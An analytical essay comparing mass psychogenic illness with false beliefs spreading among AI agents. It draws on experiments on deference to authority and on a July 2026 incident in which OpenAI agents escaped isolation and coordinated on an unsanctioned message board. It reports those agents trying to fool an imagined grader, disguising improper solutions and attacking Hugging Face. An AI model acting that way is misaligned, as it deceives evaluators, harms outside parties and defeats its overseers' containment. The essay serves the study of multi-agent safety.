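Here *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j* and 0 otherwise. β is the chance that one believing source convinces a reader in one step, and δ is the chance that a believer drops the statement. The part in square brackets is the usual infection rule.

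When only a few agents hold the statement, the model predicts that it will spread if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

The spectral radius ρ(*A*) measures how strongly influence builds up as it circulates through the network. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another, and 2 for a coordinator and four workers that exchange messages only with the coordinator. If, for illustration, β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3, the statement spreads in the first group, where βρ(*A*) is 0.4 and exceeds δ, and dies out in the second, where βρ(*A*) is 0.2.

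This criterion fails for one-way chains, a common arrangement. Nothing circulates in such a chain, so ρ(*A*) is zero and the criterion never predicts growth. Yet when Xie and colleagues sent a harmless codeword down a chain of five agents, it reached 92 percent of them on average. An error can spread down a chain without building up if each agent passes it to the next. Xie and colleagues themselves call the criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

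They also tested where an error does the most damage, using two frameworks in which workers communicate through a coordinator. When the false statement started with the coordinator, the infection rate was 100 percent in both frameworks. When it started with a worker, the rate was 15.9 percent in one and 9.7 percent in the other. If these are shares of the agents, the low figures are surprising, because one infected worker in a group of four would already be 25 percent. Perhaps the worker often ignored the statement, or the coordinator never called on that worker.

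The coordinator's links could fully explain why an error spreads further from it than from other agents. The model predicts this difference without representing authority, since β is the same for every agent. But the experiment can't rule out deference to a superior, because the agent with the most links was also the one in charge.

### Trust and position

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, use a model that includes both trust and position. It comes from research on human opinion, and they found that it closely matched how groups of language models changed their answers. If *b*ᵢ is the strength of agent *i*'s belief, from 0 to 1, then

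$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i b_i(0) + (1-\gamma_i)\Bigl[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,b_j(t)\Bigr]$$

The agent gives weight γ, its stubbornness, to its original opinion and weight α to its latest opinion. *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of its trust in others that goes to agent *j*. An agent with authority would get a high *w* even from readers that have other sources, while one with wide reach would appear in many other agents' sums.

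In an invented group of five agents, one holds a false belief at full strength and never changes it. The other four start at 0, have a stubbornness of 0.2 and give no weight to their own latest opinion. The table shows where these four settle, leaving out the coordinator in groups that have one.

| Arrangement | Final strength of belief |
|---|---|
| A worker holds the false belief, and workers read only the coordinator | 0.31 |
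| The coordinator holds the false belief, and workers read only the coordinator | 0.80 |
| All read one another and trust everyone equally | 0.50 |
| All read one another and give the false believer half their trust | 0.67 |

Moving the stubborn agent to the coordinator's place raises the workers' belief from 0.31 to 0.80. The workers now give it all their trust, but they would do the same for any coordinator because they read nobody else. Doubling the trust in the stubborn agent without changing any links raises the others' belief from 0.50 to 0.67. A false belief can therefore spread further because of its holder's position or because readers trust its holder more than their other sources. To measure the effect of authority, an experiment has to hold the number of readers constant.

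### The same claim from a vice president and an intern

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, sent the same false claim to one reader at a time and changed only the identity of the agent reporting it. In their simulated company, a reviewer agent had to determine the cause of a technical incident. Another agent blamed an outside vendor, although company records showed an internal cause. Each identity appeared in 120 runs, spread evenly over ten models.

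| Who made the claim | Runs in which the reviewer opened any record | Runs in which the reviewer publicly blamed the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president with power over the reviewer | 94 | 24 |
| Senior lawyer | 111 | 8 |
| Agent with no title | 116 | 5 |
| Intern | 117 | 2 |

So authority affects agents even when it brings no extra readers. It seems to work mainly by discouraging them from checking. Of the 42 reviewers that opened no record, 37 blamed the vendor, compared with 2 of the 438 that opened at least one. Reviewers chose for themselves whether to look, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between identities, which the experimenters controlled. All but 3 of the 480 reviewers published the same conclusion they had reached privately, so they weren't just being polite to a superior.

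The vice president in this experiment had both a title and control over the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings. In a further 48 runs, Ma and colleagues varied the two independently. Reviewers reached a wrong conclusion in 50 percent of runs when a vice president had this control and 58 percent when an engineer had it. Without it, the figures were 25 percent for the vice president and 33 percent for the engineer. Having control raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, while the vice president's title lowered it by 8.

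With only 12 runs for each combination, the effect of power could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). Ma and colleagues also chose two of the three models because they were sensitive to authority in the main experiment. The third, GPT-5.6 Terra, made no errors under any condition. Even in the main experiment, four of the ten models never blamed the vendor on the vice president's word.

These results separate the effect of authority from the effect of reach for a single reader, but not for a group. Separating them in a group would require an experiment that gives a coordinator's title and powers sometimes to the agent in the middle of the network and sometimes to one at the edge. Until that is done, nobody can say how much of the difference Xie and colleagues found between coordinators and workers is due to deference.

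### Expert labels and expert training

Evidence on expert titles is mixed. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents discuss for 12 turns which of two pieces of writing was better. One agent was called "General Public", and the other had one of nine titles suggesting formal position (such as Judge), personal respect (such as Mentor) or expertise (such as Specialist). They then measured how far the General Public agent moved toward its partner's initial choice.

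They concluded that expertise and respect had more influence than formal position. For GPT-4o on one set of texts, agreement rose by about 2 points by the fourth turn when the partner's title conveyed formal position, and by about 8 points when it conveyed either expertise or respect. But their figures for DeepSeek R1 on the same texts show rises of 10 to 12 points for all three kinds of title. The ranking may therefore be peculiar to GPT-4o.

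Titled agents also did not influence the others when they scored both texts equally. Choi and colleagues attribute the influence mainly to titled agents keeping their positions while untitled agents remained flexible. In terms of the model that Abedini and colleagues use, a title may work by increasing both its holder's stubbornness and other agents' trust. A teacher's status presumably works more through how pupils respond to it than through the teacher's stubbornness.

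A title in a prompt gives an agent no new knowledge. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) built a simulator called CoevolveSim to compare such labels with real differences in training. Its 48 agents each judge whether a statement about a medicine is correct, incorrect or neither. One false statement was that ethinylestradiol treats dry cough.

Each agent first answered alone. In each of the next ten rounds, its prompt listed how many of its neighbors agreed with the statement, disagreed or were unsure, along with their roles, such as "clinical physician" or "mathematician". Then it answered again. The agents saw no arguments and had no memory of earlier rounds. Savcisens and colleagues measured belief by the probability the model gave each answer.

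They compared four kinds of group:

- identical general-purpose models with the same role
- identical general-purpose models with random roles
- a mixture of general-purpose and specialist models with random roles
- the same mixture with roles that matched each model's training.

The specialists were small models from the same family, with further training in fields such as medicine or chemistry. The experiment had 2,560 runs, which covered 20 statements and 32 networks. An earlier version, which Savcisens and colleagues released in July 2026, had 1,280 runs.

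Random roles made individual agents' beliefs less steady. In the random networks, beliefs moved by an average of 7 percentage points per round, up from 3, but much of this movement was back and forth. The share of agents holding the most common answer rose by only 3 to 4 points over ten rounds. With specialists added, it rose by 17 to 19 points. Matching the roles to the models' training made no detectable difference. The type of network changed the size of some effects but not their direction.

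This doesn't mean that specialists are better at spreading a belief, because identical models mostly agreed from the start and their roles could add little agreement. Groups with specialists started with about 70 percent of agents holding the most common answer and still ended up agreeing less than the identical models with random roles. CoevolveSim also measured agreement, which could form around a true or false statement.

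The study gives a reason to doubt that a job title alone makes an agent a leader. When all the agents ran on the same model, few were consistently more influential than others. With specialists, differences between agents accounted for 5.75 percent of the variation in influence when roles were random and 2.95 percent when they were matched. This fits the small experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which a reporter's title mattered less than the reporter's power over the reader.

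### Claims that sound official

Xie and colleagues also tested how the wording of a false claim affects its spread. When a message simply stated the claim, the claim almost never appeared in the group's finished work, except in one setting where it appeared 47 percent of the time. When the message presented the claim as official policy, the claim appeared in 85 to 100 percent of runs in five frameworks and in 32 to 52 percent in the sixth. Presenting it as an urgent security warning had a similar effect.

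The large difference can't be due to reach if the message entered at the same place each time. But besides lending authority to a claim, official wording may turn it into an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. Also, the urgent warning is a message rather than an official response. To test a response, researchers could have a coordinator pause the work without giving a reason, then count how many agents conclude that there is a fault.

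### How agents may learn to defer

Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that OpenAI believes training played an important role in making its agents defer to one another. In this training, a coordinator gives parts of a task to other agents, called subagents.

Training could teach a subagent to follow any agent that gives it instructions, rather than only its own coordinator. If the reward depends on the whole task, a subagent usually helps to earn it by doing what the coordinator asks, and wastes time by arguing, so training makes it more likely to comply. If every instruction during training comes from a legitimate coordinator, following any agent earns the same reward as following only the coordinator.

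OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that obeyed a peer that had made itself coordinator, which fits the broader habit. OpenAI's technical report also lists messages between agents as one reason they abandoned their assigned goals. But these observations come from a single incident, and agents that were already looking for a way to cheat may have been easy to persuade. Comparing one model with and without subagent training would provide much stronger evidence. Anderson suspects that Anthropic trains its agents in a similar way, and says confirming this would help show how readily such training produces the behavior.

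Subagent training is probably not the only cause. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, reviewers checked less when a vice president controlled their performance ratings, even though agents have no careers to protect. A model could have learned this behavior from the many accounts of cautious employees in its training text.

Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* that OpenAI plans to train models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels. This could protect agents from a self-appointed leader. It would do little about a legitimate coordinator that mistakenly believes a database is read-only, because its instructions arrive through an approved channel.

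### Standing outside the group

A teacher has authority before an outbreak begins because a school has hired her and her pupils know whether she has been right before. A doctor has a license and can lose it. People therefore have some reason to believe them, even if they are wrong about a suspected gas leak.

An agent may have authority because of one line in a prompt or its place in the workflow. A coordinator, for example, may be a copy of the same model as its workers, with no special knowledge of the subject. It sees more reports than they do, which is a reason to listen to it, but those reports may all go back to one mistaken note. Its workers can't tell from its rank whether it has checked a claim, so a record of where each claim came from would be useful.

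Some deference is sensible in both cases. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines "authority deference bias" as influence beyond what an authority's evidence would justify. The reviewers that blamed the vendor showed this bias, because they could have opened the records that contradicted the vice president. The definition is harder to apply to a frightened pupil, since she can't inspect the ventilation system and her teacher may be her best source.

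The evidence on authority is also better for agents than for people. Ma and colleagues changed only who made a claim, whereas no experiment has varied the official response to a human outbreak. The human pattern is therefore not properly established, so the experiments with agents can't confirm it.

Engineers can also remove a sender's title before another agent reads the message, whereas a school cannot hide a teacher's position from students. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* cites research in which hiding such labels made people less likely to give authorities too much weight. But removing the title would not reduce the number of agents that read the message.

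## Ambiguous threats and the false belief about a grader in July 2026

Many human outbreaks begin with a possible danger that people can't easily check, such as a strange smell. An agent has no body to protect, so the closest equivalent is something it can't check that may keep it from completing its task or getting credit for it.

An impossible task is one example of an ambiguous threat, because it looks to the agent much like a task it has not solved yet. An unexplained failure is another. When a save to a database fails, the agent has to guess whether it made a mistake, the network was slow or someone blocked the save. The agent may also be unable to see its grader, the program or model that scores its finished work. Developers train agents by rewarding high scores, so a guess about the grader can change what an agent does.

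All three were present in July 2026 during a test at OpenAI, where a false belief about the grader influenced the work of hundreds of agents for days. The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work at METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI. They examined the records at OpenAI's offices.

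### Tasks that could not be done

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can attack software. Each of its 898 tasks gives the agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to reach a secret piece of text called a flag (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). The agent then submits the flag as proof that it got in.

Some flaws can't be used this way, for instance because they only make the program crash, so some tasks are impossible even though nobody intended them to be. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, by abstatisticalconsulting, reports that the test's creators estimated that 60 to 70 percent of the tasks are solvable in the standard configuration.

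An agent can't easily tell whether its task is impossible. When Wang and colleagues gave models two hours per task, the best one solved 157 and failed 741. If 35 percent of the tasks are impossible, that is about 314 tasks, or 42 percent of the failures. Failing would therefore raise the chance that a task was impossible only from 35 to 42 percent. Many agents at OpenAI worked for days, which made their failures stronger evidence, and some found specific reasons why their flaw could not work.

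Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unsanctioned message board. By these figures, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one that some model had solved. Part of this gap may be due to time, since an agent stops once it solves its task but keeps looking if the task is impossible. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board.

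Agents had broken rules on impossible tasks before July. In May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on online files and the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to get around the restriction. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents for it. Neither agent had a theory about how a grader would read its transcript, so the later belief can't fully explain what happened in July.

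An impossible task somewhat resembles the inescapable stress that precedes many motor outbreaks. Unlike a girl in a convent, who could not leave, an agent can stop, but OpenAI's models rarely did. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognizing a broken task and stopping safely. This should help when an agent can show that its task is impossible, but an agent that stopped whenever it was stuck would also abandon many solvable tasks.

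### How the belief arose

On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could read it. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and had wiped an earlier message board two days earlier. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 percent of the agents ran on one unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

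Within hours, the agents had found a shortcut that produced the flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they believed a grader would read each agent's transcript, the record of everything it had done, and disqualify any flag the agent had not obtained through the intended flaw.

The agents had good reasons to think so. Some had gained internet access and read the ExploitGym paper, where Wang and colleagues call capturing the flag "necessary but not sufficient" for success. In the published test, a second model then reads the full transcript to judge whether the agent used the intended flaw. The task instructions also included a warning that agents would fail if they used any other approach. The agents wrongly assumed that OpenAI was running the test as published, but OpenAI had written its own version of the grader, which checked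 only the flag.

The belief may have become more certain as it spread. One post that OpenAI quotes warned that flags from the shortcut "MAY FAIL" the check. On the morning of July 9, the agent that had started the board told another agent, without hedging, that the grader was "STRICT_CAUSAL", meaning that it would check how an agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI does not say when the "MAY FAIL" post appeared, so it may have come after the July 9 message. The board also limited the length of messages, which left little room for qualifications.

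### A new coordinator and the "poisoned" agents

The agent that received this description had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes. After reading them, the new agent reasoned that it did not need to inspect one piece of source code because its predecessor had already done so. Relying on notes saves work, but it can also pass on the predecessor's mistakes.

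The new agent then made itself a coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10 percent of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to it. The belief about the grader existed before this coordinator arrived, but the coordinator gave other agents assignments based on that belief.

Agents called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen the flag for their own task through the shortcut. They thought the grader would find where the flag first appeared in the transcript and disqualify them, even if they later staged a capture that looked proper. Wang and colleagues describe a judge that considers the whole transcript, so the agents seem to have added the idea about the flag's first appearance themselves.

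The idea affected how agents treated one another. Some warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task. Others pressed poisoned agents to run experiments that could ruin those agents' chances, arguing that they had nothing left to lose. One told a reluctant agent that there would be "NO scoring value loss" and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent appears to have agreed, though it could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

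From the evening of July 9 until July 11, most of the activity on the board consisted of projects to fool or get around the imagined check. The agents tried to disguise improper solutions as proper ones, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it. OpenAI calls the effort a "failed metagame" because the agents were trying to outwit a check that did not exist and gained no points by doing so.

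### Why no agent could disprove it

The obvious way to test the belief was to submit a flag from the shortcut and see whether it passed. But the system shut each agent down once it had submitted, so no agent could report its result. On the board, a pass and a failure looked the same because the agent stopped posting either way. The belief also discouraged agents from testing it, because those that held it expected to waste their only submission.

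Some agents arranged for an automatic signal to reach the board after they had submitted. A few signals arrived, but most showed only that something had read the flag, and one revealed part of the command that started the grader. Wijk and colleagues found no signal that showed whether an agent had passed, though they could not determine how the last attempt went. The agent that first proposed these signals removed its own signal minutes before it submitted, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed what the others might learn.

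The same group gave up other false beliefs quickly. The agents' isolated computers sometimes reset without explanation, and an early theory was that they were running out of memory. The theory lost support after agents reported resets on computers with plenty of free memory. Later, one agent predicted when the next wave of resets would come, and others pointed out that it had not come.

An agent can continue after a reset and tell the others about it. The belief about the grader may therefore have lasted because no evidence could get back to the group, rather than because the agents accepted whatever they read on the board. However, this comparison is weakened by the fact that the theories about resets had no published paper behind them, so agents also had less reason to keep them.

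### Comparison with the Tennessee outbreak

The table sets the incident beside the outbreak at Warren County High School.

| | Tennessee, 1998 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous threat | A smell like gasoline | A grader the agents could not see |
| Index case | A teacher | Unknown |
| Reasons for the belief | The smell, sick classmates, an alarm and ambulances | A paper and the task instructions |
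| What spread | Symptoms and the idea of a poison | A claim about the grader, at most |
| Outside evidence | Officials tested the school and announced the results | No agent learned its result |
| How it ended | Illness subsided, but some people still blamed the school | Many agents stopped running, and nobody corrected the belief |

The agents were a closed group only in that they were cut off from information about what happened to an agent's work after it submitted. They had reached the internet, and the belief came partly from what they read there.

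The agents also had better evidence for their belief than the students had for their fear of gas. A student who noticed a smell and saw ambulances had some reason to suspect a leak, but the agents had a description of the exact check, written by the people who designed the test. If OpenAI had used the published grader, the same reasoning would have led the agents to a true belief.

Many agents had access to the paper and instructions, and most were copies of one model, so each could have reached the belief on its own. The Tennessee survey compared students who knew an ill classmate with students who did not. Nobody has made a similar comparison between agents that had read about the grader on the board and agents that had not.

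Unlike a student's headache, the belief was also useful, because the agents were trying to pass and used it to decide what to work on next. A closer human comparison might be a rumor among students about how an examiner marks papers. Such a rumor can be wrong and waste a great deal of effort, but nobody would call it mass psychogenic illness.

The two groups also differed in the share of members involved. A quarter of the students in the Tennessee survey had been ill. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90 percent joined it. But unlike the students, who didn't choose to feel sick, the agents decided whether to join, and a few refused because they considered it unethical.

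### What the record cannot show

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but Wijk and colleagues studied only about 1,300 transcripts. They chose these mainly by searching for agents that had used the board, so they can't say whether agents that never saw it held the same belief. If those agents held it just as often, contagion would explain very little. Studies of human outbreaks have much the same problem when they start with schools that have already had an outbreak.

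Nobody has counted how many agents believed in the check. At least 20 percent of those studied showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and earlier estimates that used looser criteria were around 50 percent. Neither figure measures belief, because an agent could believe in the check without trying to defeat it.

The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, although it made mistakes and was one of the two models involved in the incident. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication and allowed only thirty direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

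The record also doesn't show how the agents would have responded to a correction, because nobody told them that the grader checked only the flag. A correction might have removed their reason to attack Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have made them any more honest. They might have submitted the flags from the shortcut at once, and OpenAI would have received falsely high scores.

### Mistaken explanations in the AI Village

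A milder case comes from the AI Village, a public project in which agents from several companies share a group chat and work toward goals. AI Digest, which runs it, asked the agents to spend a week debating one another. They missed speeches and ran into computer problems, which they blamed on bugs in the platform. An organizer told them that almost all their earlier "bugs" had been their own misclicks or misunderstandings. They still spent the last two days documenting bugs instead of debating.

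When the agents tested the bugs they had reported, they could not reproduce 48 percent of them. This is some evidence that the organizer was right, but AI Digest's summary overstates it by presenting it as proof. Some real faults occur only intermittently, and the figure doesn't show how many of the other reports described real bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, which includes a warning that it may contain mistakes.

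The agent Gemini 2.5 Pro kept trying to send a report about the failures. Each time an attempt failed, probably through the agent's own error, it took the failure as further proof that the platform was broken. The belief partly caused the failures that seemed to confirm it, just as fear of an illness can cause dizziness that seems to confirm the illness.

Correction by a person does not always help. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes agents that spent a day looking for a document that did not exist. When people told them so, the agents interpreted the correction as gaslighting. They treated their logs of the search as evidence that the document was real.

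Agents also made the opposite mistake. During a game in which some agents were secretly saboteurs, an agent called Claude Code had a technical failure and the others voted it out. An organizer confirmed that the failure was real, but one agent still recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

An episode in August 2026 looks more like a human outbreak, because it began with a real threat. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by a spectator, floomf2653, reconstructs it from the project's public logs. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on a prediction market, and someone broke into its account and sent most of the money away. Users then urged it to repay the loan. GLM-5.2, an agent whose job was to look after the other agents' well-being, told the group that this was a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". About half an hour later,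 Claude Opus 4.6 changed an instruction in its memory from ignoring spam to ignoring all pressure over the loan.

The next day, Claude Opus 4.5 found a message in its own account asking for money to go to the lender. It had passed on this request the day before, but did not remember doing so and concluded that someone had impersonated it. GLM-5.2 accepted this explanation. The spectator argues that the message seemed foreign because it contradicted the story the group had settled on. A simpler possibility is that the message was missing from the agent's memory file, and the group's story then made impersonation seem likely. In either case, the false alarm followed a real break-in, much as a false alarm about illness can follow a real smell.

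False claims also spread in the Village when there was no threat. One agent imagined a list of 93 contacts, every other agent came to believe in it, and the group lost more than eight hours, according to the project's team, whom Carrigan quotes in *Why we need a machine sociology #4*. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a charity that turned down a tool the agents had built. One agent told the others that the charity had also "validated" the tool, and they repeated this to other organizations in increasingly exaggerated forms. Nobody knows whether an ambiguous threat makes a false claim more likely to spread, because nobody has counted how often the Village's agents rejected claims with and without one.

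## Telling a spreading belief from a shared cause

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted on a false belief about their grader in July 2026, and nobody knows how many of them would have formed that belief on their own. Doctors face a similar question when forty pupils at a school feel sick on the same morning. The pupils may have fallen ill because they saw one another fall ill, or because they all ate the same food.

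### How investigators tell the causes apart

Investigators look at when each person fell ill. People who breathe in a gas together tend to fall ill at about the same time, while an infection usually takes many hours or days to make the next person ill. Psychogenic symptoms can pass from person to person within minutes. Jones cites a journal editorial that said this pattern occurs in no other illness. But some psychogenic outbreaks don't show it, and a gas drifting down a corridor could also produce a new case every few minutes.

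It therefore helps to know who could see or hear whom. If symptoms spread by sight, a pupil with a clear view of a collapsing classmate is at higher risk than one who breathes the same air behind a partition. In most schools, though, pupils who can see each other also share the same air, lunch and teacher, which makes it hard to separate the two causes.

Attack rates, the share of people in each group who fall ill, can help distinguish a poison from contagion. A poison should affect some rooms or meals more than others, while contagion should spread among friends. The Tennessee survey supported contagion on both counts. Either finding alone would be weaker evidence, since friends often spend time in the same places. It is also evidence against a poison when people with the same supposed exposure stay well.

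Laboratory tests can find a poison, but running many of them can also produce abnormal results by chance. Laboratories often set the normal range for a test to cover 95 percent of healthy people, so a healthy person who has 20 independent tests has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one abnormal result. Jones suggests that doctors may stop after basic tests if the results are normal, the patients are stable and the circumstances fit a psychogenic outbreak.

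Symptoms often return when patients go back to the place where they fell ill. This alone is weak evidence of a spreading belief, because a poison still in the building would have the same effect. The evidence is stronger if someone removed the suspected source before the patients returned, as workers in Tennessee did when they refilled the dry drains.

None of these clues is decisive, and Jones notes that doctors have reported exceptions to every typical feature of a psychogenic outbreak.

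### Outbreaks with a real cause

An outbreak at a British school in 1990 fit the psychogenic pattern very well. The sick pupils, many of them girls, had stomach pain, nausea and vomiting, and they fell ill and recovered quickly. Some breathed too fast, and the illness seemed to spread by line of sight. Tests later found cucumber contaminated with pesticide. Pupils who had eaten it may have frightened others into feeling sick, so poisoning and spread by sight can occur in the same outbreak.

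Investigators diagnosed mass psychogenic illness among garment-makers in Puerto Rico, most of them women, after a cursory look at their workplace. Others later traced the illness to toxic fumes, which had caused respiratory and degenerative diseases and killed some of the workers. Psychogenic symptoms usually pass quickly, so lasting damage should have prompted a longer search, but early in an outbreak nobody knows which symptoms will last.

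### The dispute over Havana syndrome

Havana syndrome is the popular name for illnesses that US diplomats and intelligence officers in Cuba began reporting in late 2016. They described headaches, dizziness, ringing in the ears and trouble concentrating, and some had first heard a high-pitched noise or felt pressure in the head. More than 1,400 people connected to the US government have now reported such incidents worldwide, according to *What the House report says about Havana Syndrome* (Silverman, 2026).

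In 2022, the IC Experts Panel, a group of scientists and doctors convened by US intelligence officials, concentrated on the incidents that were hardest to explain. People suddenly heard a sound or felt pressure, sometimes on only one side of the head, and sensed that the sound or pressure came from a particular place or direction. They had vertigo or ear pain at nearly the same moment. The panel found that these incidents did not meet most of the criteria for mass psychogenic illness and that psychological and social factors alone could not account for them. It concluded that pulsed radio waves were a plausible explanation, though research on their effects in people was scarce.

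The panel studied only cases that no known medical or environmental condition could explain. Any collection of hundreds of illnesses will contain a few odd ones. The panel also said that stress and heightened alertness to danger could explain other incidents, so the 1,400 reports may have several causes. The television station KEYT reported that another group of scientists, working for the State Department, reviewed about 200 cases and could not explain about 15 percent of them.

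Later evidence seemed to weaken the case for an attack. A 2024 study by the National Institutes of Health found no significant evidence of brain injury on scans. The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025) reported that most intelligence agencies thought it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible. Two agencies were more open to the possibility, with low confidence. Even if the majority was right, the illnesses may not be psychogenic, because ordinary diseases or environmental hazards could also have caused them.

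In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, withdrew that assessment and a similar one from 2023. Her office said the assessments left out relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis and relied on an ethically flawed medical study (Lillis, *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’*). On December 8 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) released a report accusing the CIA and some NIH researchers of "highly questionable behaviors" and of trying to cover them up. The NIH director then opened an investigation into the agency's research on the illnesses.

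If these accusations are true, they remove some of the evidence against an attack without adding evidence for one. The committee's report does not determine a cause. The cause remains unknown, and may stay unknown for older cases because doctors examined some patients long after the symptoms began. The panel had advised collecting measurements within hours.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If doctors mistake a poisoning for a psychogenic outbreak, people may keep breathing the poison, as in Puerto Rico. Patients may also lose access to treatment. Some people with Havana syndrome complained that the CIA had dismissed their symptoms as mass hysteria, KVIA reported. In a House Intelligence Committee (2026) statement, the committee's chairman alleged that the withdrawn assessments had been used to "impede their access to medical care".

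When officials mistake a psychogenic outbreak for a poisoning, they close schools and pay for tests that find nothing. Repeated testing can also prolong the outbreak, because it suggests to patients that doctors suspect a poison. Jones writes that telling people early that an outbreak is psychogenic may stop it from spreading, but they may be angry and distrustful if they think nobody looked properly for a physical cause.

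A simple calculation helps to compare the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that there is a real exposure, *M* the cost of missing it, and *F* the cost of a search that finds nothing. If a search would reliably find a real exposure, it is worthwhile on average when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If missing a poison would be 20 times as bad as a fruitless search, the right-hand side is 1/21, so a search makes sense even when the chance of a poison is only 5 percent. Each thorough test that finds nothing lowers *p*, so investigators need not search forever.

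### Copies that make the same mistake

Agents can reach the same conclusion without any contact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives two examples. When 30 agents built on the same model came online together to write a game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents wrote short stories with no guidance on the subject, and several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

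The story title is the best evidence of the three for a shared cause, because agents in different runs presumably could not read one another's work. The branch name is nearly as good, since the agents started at the same moment and had little time to copy. In the third example, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, and more than half decided to write either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can translate its own code. This example is harder to interpret because the agents could talk to one another, so some may have copied the idea.

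These agents acted alike because they had the same model, the same software and nearly the same context. Anthropic describes this under the heading "Failures from conformity", but conformity usually means adjusting to other people, and these agents may not have adjusted to anyone. Acting alike can still have serious consequences. In one run, agents submitting jobs to the same limited system sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117.

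Anderson distinguishes "agent-agent spread", in which agents pass on an idea, from "environment-agent spread", in which something in their shared surroundings affects many of them separately. For example, an ambiguous error message in a company's code could affect every agent that works there. Selection could also explain why agents in a group share a belief. Anderson points out that agents in the July incident were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. Agents on the board may therefore have been alike before they read any posts.

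Investigators of an agent incident have better records than doctors do. Software can log every file and message that an agent reads, so investigators can see exactly which agents read the claim before repeating it. But the log doesn't show whether an agent would have made the same claim without reading it.

### Running agents alone and together

To measure how much a belief spreads, researchers can run the same agents alone, run them together and compare. The measure is the rate together minus the rate alone:

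$$\text{excess} = r_{\text{together}} - r_{\text{alone}}$$

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers give 400 agents the same task on separate computers and make each agent's first attempt to save a record fail. Eighty of them, or 20 percent, wrongly conclude that the database is read-only. The researchers then give the same task, with the same failure, to another 400 agents in 20 groups of 20 and let the agents in each group share notes. This time 260 agents, or 65 percent, reach the false conclusion, which is 45 percentage points more than when the agents worked separately.

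About 80 of the 260 would probably have made the mistake anyway, so we can attribute the other 180 to working in a group. Someone who saw only the groups might blame contagion for all 260. The table adds two more invented cases.

| Invented case | Alone | Together | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A save fails once | 20% | 65% | +45 points |
| The manual wrongly calls the database read-only | 63% | 65% | +2 points |
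| Agents can easily try again | 20% | 5% | −15 points |

In the second case, nearly all the agreement comes from the manual, so keeping the agents apart would barely reduce it. In the third, the group corrects mistakes that agents working alone would have kept.

This comparison can still mislead. Twenty agents that save at the same time may overload the database and cause more failures than one agent would, which would raise the rate in groups even if no agent read another's notes. A third set of groups, in which agents work side by side but cannot communicate, would reveal this effect. The instructions must also be the same for all agents. When Yu and colleagues compared agents asked alone with agents in groups, the lone agents also had no web to search, so the difference between those rates does not measure spread alone.

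The number of groups matters more than the number of agents. If a false belief either spreads to a whole group or never starts there, the 65 percent could come from 13 groups in which every agent believes it and 7 in which none do. The researchers would then have, in effect, 20 independent results rather than 400, and the margin of error would be about 21 points either way instead of 5.

### Experiments on cheating

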